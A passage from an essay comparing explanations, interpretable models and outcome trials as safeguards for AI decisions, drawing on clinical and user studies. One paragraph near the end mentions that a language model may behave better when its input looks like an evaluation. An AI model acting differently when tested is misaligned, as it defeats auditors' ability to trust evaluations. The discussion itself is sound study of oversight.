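The researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps showed the model focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. For patients over 80, a heatmap could highlight low bone density. To learn from this, a clinician has to notice the bones, remember that bone density falls with age, and infer that the model is using age to diagnose pneumonia. Someone reading a scorecard would see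 points for being 80 or over. The study is therefore good evidence against heatmaps as a safeguard but little evidence about readable models. The clinicians were also younger than average, and they were answering a web survey, which differs from working on a hospital ward.

### People who agree more often

Explanations in newer experiments are often sentences written by a language model. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose listings on which it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants saw explanations. Separately, half saw the AI's conclusions from the photos alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall advice. The table divides the same 240 people in each of these two ways.

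| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Photo and specification advice as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the share of correct decisions is

p × (correct advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (wrong advice rejected)

With p at 0.75, this gives an accuracy of about 62% without explanations and 65% with them. A company could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions, even though the gain came mainly from people becoming more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right. They would have scored 75% by agreeing every time. At the upper end of the confidence interval, explanations raise the rejection of wrong advice by only about four points.

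By the same formula, the separate photo and specification advice makes people more accurate if the AI is right more than about 55% of the time and less accurate otherwise. This matters to an auditor because a display that improved accuracy on average would still make decisions worse for any group of cases where the AI fell below that rate.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, got a similar result with 320 people, who predicted students' results or adults' incomes. GPT-4o's explanations did not significantly change accuracy, though people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation. In exploratory analyses, much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people new to AI were even worse at telling good advice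 from bad. With text explanations, they switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong and they were right.

This makes sense if the explanation argues for the answer. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write its explanations as an experienced car appraiser, and a good argument for a wrong price contains few signs that the price is wrong. People may do better with explanations they can check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, explanations that pointed to specific parts of the evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, quotes a participant who could sometimes spot errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, but overreliance did not fall significantly.

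Explanations have had mixed results with doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations. The averages also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show that the explanations helped anyone catch the AI's errors.

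In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of the scan with training images reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further drop could easily be chance. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would, though with ten participants the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

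Small samples are a common weakness. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and calls this kind of research "methodologically fragile". It rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as being at high risk of bias, and excludes another 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with better decisions in several studies. Feature attributions, such as heatmaps, more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, covering more than medicine, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it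 further.

### Simple form and understanding

Most of these studies explained a black box, and people might understand a readable model better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022) with two surveys of 168 people each. People who worked in schools saw models that predict whether a student will fail, and people who worked in property saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Everyone used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box, with or without SHAP. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

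Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. The decision tree did worst on the second task, because people tended to name the feature at the top or bottom of the diagram even when another mattered more. In the schools survey, the people given the least information, a black box without SHAP, predicted the output best.

The comparison is weaker evidence against readable models than it seems. All participants saw a list of the features that mattered most overall, so even those shown the black box had a partial explanation of it. With about 160 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Some participants also misread the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the case in front of them. Finally, the study tested whether people could predict a model's output,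 not whether they could tell when that output was wrong.

Still, Bell and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people will understand a model just because its form is simple. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing the weights of a two-feature model clearly helped people, but those who saw all eight weights of a larger model were worse at predicting its output than any other group. An owner who calls a model interpretable should be able to show that its users can predict its output and find its most important features. Training users may be enough to fix some misunderstandings, such as the one about the top of the tree.

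### The argument from medicines

If explanations are often unfaithful and people can't use them to catch errors, the money spent on them might be better spent on testing. London (2019) compares medical AI with medicines that doctors use because trials show that they work, even if nobody knows how, and Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) make a similar comparison. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Nicolson and colleagues quote a recent call for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. Jabbour, whose heatmaps failed to help people catch errors, also wants researchers to validate models carefully to find biases before deployment.

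One reply, drawn from Rudin's case for readable models, is that a trial of a system shows how well it does on average, but a defendant or patient needs to know whether it is right about them. Suppose a clerk records five earlier offences for a defendant who has one. A trial can measure how often such mistakes happen, but it wouldn't identify this one. If the score comes from a short public list of rules, the defendant's lawyer can see that the number of offences decided it, check that number and have it corrected.

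Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, think Rudin underestimates post hoc methods. An incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault, and a complete one can overwhelm the reader, as the apartment experiments suggest. But they accept that a saliency map could omit a feature crucial to finding bias. They also doubt that readable models can match black boxes in tasks such as image recognition, whereas on tabular data the loss of accuracy is often small. Where no good readable model exists, Rudin's reply is much less help to the patient, and the case for testing is stronger.

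### Which failures a trial would catch

A trial can catch a stable bias if it measures the right outcome in enough people. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients overall but 20% of those in a group that makes up 5% of the total. A trial needs about 90 patients from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which means about 1,800 patients in total if it recruits at random. It also has to measure the outcome the hospital cares about. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need would have passed any trial that compared its predictions with actual costs. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, tells readers to ask how a study defined its label and whether it reports results for subgroups.

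Even a careful trial would miss some biases if the model had no influence on treatment. Suppose a hospital had run the pneumonia model in the background while doctors treated patients as usual. Patients with asthma would still have received fast, aggressive care and survived, so the model's low risk scores for them would have looked correct. The trial would have exposed the mistake only if the model had been allowed to send asthmatic patients home. Doctors could see the problem in the readable model without putting anyone at risk. This is probably the best single case for Rudin's side, though the doctors had to know already that asthma is dangerous.

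Testing works well for catching shortcuts that fail at a new site. Zech and colleagues studied a pneumonia detector that scored well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and much worse at a third. A trial at the third hospital would have revealed the drop even if nobody could find the cue in the X-rays. But one new site may not be enough. If the shortcut fails at one hospital in ten, a trial at five randomly chosen hospitals has a 41% chance of including one where it fails, and raising the chance to 90% takes 22 hospitals. A hospital that later buys a different scanner may in effect become a new site, so testing has to continue after the trial.

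Trials are worst at catching failures triggered by rare combinations of features. If such a combination occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has less than a 10% chance of including one. With 30,000 patients the chance is 95%, but a single failure would look like an ordinary error. An auditor reading a short scorecard could find the rule that causes the failure before any patient triggered it. The auditor might miss it in an additive model with thousands of terms, and a heatmap for an ordinary patient wouldn't show it at all.

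The comparison with medicines also fails for systems that can behave differently when tested. A pill has the same effect whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a language model may behave better when its input looks like an evaluation, and a company can give auditors different answers from the ones it gives customers. A company can also change its software after the trial, whereas a drug manufacturer that changed the active ingredient would have to test the result as a new medicine.

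### What each side would have to show

People who want testing to replace explanation would have to show that their trials cover the places and groups in which the system will work, measure outcomes that matter to patients, and continue after deployment. They would also need to estimate the harm from failures that the trials miss. For decisions about individuals, they would need another way for people to find and correct mistakes. An appeal to a person who decides the case again without seeing the model's answer might do this, but it would be expensive for a bank that refuses thousands of applications a week.

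Supporters of readable models would have to show that people with access to the model reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones. This also requires a trial, because adding an explanation to a hospital's or bank's decisions can do harm. The trial should include enough wrong predictions to measure the effect on them separately. Detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 40% to 50% takes about 390 judgements of wrong predictions in each group, if the judgements are independent.

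Testing Rudin's point about contesting decisions needs a different experiment, because people in the trials above judged apartments, cars or other people's cases, not decisions about themselves. Researchers could give 1,000 volunteers made-up loan applications, put one false entry in each file, and refuse every application. Half the volunteers would get the bank's scorecard with their points filled in, and half would get an ordinary notice with up to four reasons for the refusal. If many more people in the first group found the false entry and got the decision reversed, that would be direct evidence that scorecards help people contest decisions, a benefit that trials of the model's accuracy can't measure.
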